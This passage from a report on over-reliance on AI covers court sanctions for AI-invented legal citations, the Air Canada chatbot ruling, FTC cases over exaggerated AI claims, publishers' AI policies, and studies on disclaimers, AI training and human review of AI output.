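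Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, gave a similar explanation later that year. He had given his own lawyer cases that Google's Bard chatbot had invented, and said he had understood Bard to be a "super-charged search engine". Both explanations match the belief, common among Americans in the Searchlight survey, that a chatbot looks up exact answers in a database. That belief would explain why a lawyer would risk a career on cases that anyone could check in minutes, though people facing a penalty also have a reason to plead ignorance.

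The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented AI material. It had more than 500 cases by November 2025. Many involve people representing themselves. The database can't include fabrications that nobody noticed, so it is a poor guide to how often they occur.

Judges have usually imposed modest fines, but some penalties have been much harsher.

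| US case | What the lawyers filed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, 2023 | Six invented cases | $5,000 fine |
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, 2025 | Nine cases, eight of them invented | Fines of $1,000 to $3,000 for three lawyers, one of whom the judge also removed from the case |
| *Johnson v. Dunn*, 2025 | Two documents with invented citations | The judge removed three lawyers from the case and referred them to the state bar |
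| *Noland v. Land of the Free*, 2025 | A brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were invented | $10,000 fine |

The lawyer in *Noland* said he had written the brief himself, then used ChatGPT to improve the writing, and had not known that it might invent material. His mistake differed from Schwartz's because he thought he was using an editor, while Schwartz thought he was using a search engine. The judge in *Johnson* said she imposed a harsher penalty because fines and public embarrassment had not stopped lawyers from filing material invented by AI.

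These penalties don't depend on how reliable AI is, because lawyers are responsible for what they file. A judge would object just as much to a case that a trainee had invented. The judge in *Mata* punished the lawyers partly because they continued to stand by the invented cases after the other side and the court questioned them.

Some courts have responded with new rules. Lin notes that certain orders require lawyers to disclose or certify "AI use" in general, although the specific danger is invented sources. Such a rule can cover a harmless grammar check and still miss a fake citation. In a 2025 High Court case in London, for example, a solicitor relied on research by his client, who had used AI, and 18 of the 45 cited authorities did not exist. A rule requiring someone to read every cited case would have exposed the fake ones, whoever had used the AI.

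### Who answers for a chatbot's claims

Lawyers are expected to check an AI's answers, but customers may not have to. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It said he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline did not allow claims after travel and refused to pay.

A tribunal in British Columbia ruled for Moffatt against Air Canada in February 2024 and awarded about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also argued that the correct policy was on another page, which the chatbot had linked to. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

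The tribunal treated Moffatt's trust as reasonable without deciding whether chatbots are reliable. Air Canada knew its own policy and could correct the chatbot, so it was the better party to bear the cost of an error. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts need not follow it. The airline gave no details of how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been a language model.

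The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, has acted against companies that overstate what their AI can do. In September 2024, it announced a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

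In April 2025, the FTC brought a case against Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was 98% accurate. The FTC said independent tests on general text had found the software only 53% accurate, barely better than a coin toss. Workado agreed to stop making accuracy claims it could not support.

Advertising law works well against a specific claim such as "98% accurate", because a regulator can test it, but it is much less effective against a chatbot's confident tone, where there is no figure to test.

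### What publishers' policies assume

Scientific publishers have written some of the most detailed rules on AI, and their reasons for those rules show how they think AI works. Lin examined the policies of SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science and the American Psychological Association as they stood in April 2026. Lin praises their emphasis on disclosure, confidentiality and citation checking, but objects to several of the reasons they give.

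SAGE warns that models could "inadvertently reproduce significant text chunks" from existing sources without citing them, and APS gives a similar warning. Lin thinks these warnings reinforce the picture of a model as a lookup table, and that models more often paraphrase a source or borrow the structure of its argument without credit. An editor who searches only for matching sentences would miss uncredited paraphrases and borrowed arguments.

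This criticism is more about emphasis than accuracy. Models do sometimes reproduce text, as the tests with old riddles showed, and SAGE wrote only that they "could". But an author who worries only about copied sentences might run a plagiarism check, find nothing, and miss an argument that came from someone else's paper.

SAGE and APS also state that AI is "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this treats such thinking as something a system either has completely or lacks. Publishers could instead specify a task, such as finding a flaw in a statistical analysis, and ask how reliably a particular system does it. Over time, authors who have seen a model find a real error in their work may also stop taking the rest of the publishers' policies seriously.

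Both publishers also warn that some models have information only up to a certain date. Lin replies that a product with web search may have newer information, so publishers should ask authors how they checked the claims. The American Psychological Association tells authors that the organisation running an AI will probably have access to what they enter. The risk of entering a confidential manuscript depends on where the particular product stores the text, who can read it, and whether the company will train on it.

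Better-worded policies might not change what authors do. Lin cites an analysis in which about 70% of journals had adopted AI policies, mostly requiring disclosure. Authors rarely disclosed their use of AI, and AI-assisted writing was about as common in journals with a policy as in those without. The journals could not tell who had used AI, so disclosure brought authors some risk and little reward.

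### Whether warnings and training reduce over-reliance

Most chatbots display a short notice that they can make mistakes. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested this kind of remedy in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* by having 400 people answer logic questions or estimate quantities in pictures, first alone and then with advice from a language model. Some saw a disclaimer, others saw the uncertain parts of the advice highlighted, and others got advice that did not state the answer directly.

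These measures reduced over-reliance but generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the advice. A disclaimer beside every answer can't show which answers are wrong, so any loss of trust affects correct answers too.

A warning attached to a particular answer can work better than a general one. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and got more of the questions right. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, similar wording did not improve people's own answers. Such wording can help only if the model expresses doubt where it is more likely to be wrong, which depends on its calibration.

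Evidence on AI literacy training is discouraging. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT's recommendations available. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

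Only half the cases contained errors, so if the errors had no effect on the other cases, they lowered scores by about 23 points in the cases that contained them. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. It does show that doctors were still vulnerable to the errors after far longer training than most employees are likely to get.

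Knowing more about AI may also make people overconfident. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025), 246 people solved logic problems with AI and overestimated their scores by about four points out of 20 on average. Those with more AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. This is only a correlation, and the literacy scale may have measured enthusiasm for the technology as much as understanding of its faults. A course that teaches people how to use AI may therefore have different effects from one that makes them practise catching its mistakes.

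In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a short video on how language models work barely changed how often people agreed with the AI. A reader can't judge whether a particular statement is true just from knowing in general how the models work.

### Whether human review catches the errors

Many rules rely on a person checking the AI's output. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter warns that too many people see this as a cure-all and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is watching it. *Failure to Launch*, from the American research organisation MITRE, gives an example of misplaced trust. In a simulated fire, a robot that was supposed to lead 42 people to an exit got lost and passed obvious ways out, but 37 of them kept following it. Fewer people might follow such a robot in a real fire, because people in an experiment may trust the researchers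 to keep them safe.

Review can become harder as AI improves. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people trust accurate systems more and are then less likely to notice their failures. Article 14 of the Act explicitly mentions automation bias, so the post is too harsh in saying that it ignores such problems. But Article 14 requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias.

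A better AI can reduce the final error rate even if its reviewer becomes less alert. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI makes errors in 10% of cases and the reviewer catches 60% of them, leaving errors in 4% of cases. If a better AI makes errors in only 1% of cases and the less alert reviewer catches 20% of them, errors remain in 0.8% of cases. The reviewer's inattention matters most when a single error could be disastrous, or when an attacker can choose which case goes wrong.

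Reviewers can also make results worse by overruling an AI that is right. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People working with AI generally did better than people without it, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI, and to lower performance when the AI was better.

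A medical trial that Lin describes shows the same problem. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only two percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors using conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors using conventional resources. The doctors with access to it did not benefit from many of its good answers. Article 14 mentions the tendency to rely on AI too much but not the tendency to ignore it when it is right.

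Changing the procedure helped more than access to the AI alone. In a follow-up trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI first assessed each case independently, and the AI then wrote a summary combining the two assessments. Doctors using this procedure reached 82% to 85% accuracy, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. The cases were written descriptions, so doctors did not have to discover the symptoms themselves, as they do with real patients.

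Deciding before seeing the AI's answer also helped in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Participants followed wrong suggestions less often when they had to decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask to see it than when they got the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But the procedures that helped most were also the least popular, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason not to adopt them.

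Reviewing an AI's answer is much easier when the reviewer can check it against an independent source. A lawyer can look up a cited case in a legal database and find within minutes that it does not exist. An official who has only an AI's estimate that a visa applicant will overstay has no comparable source to check, and may have little choice but to accept or ignore the estimate.
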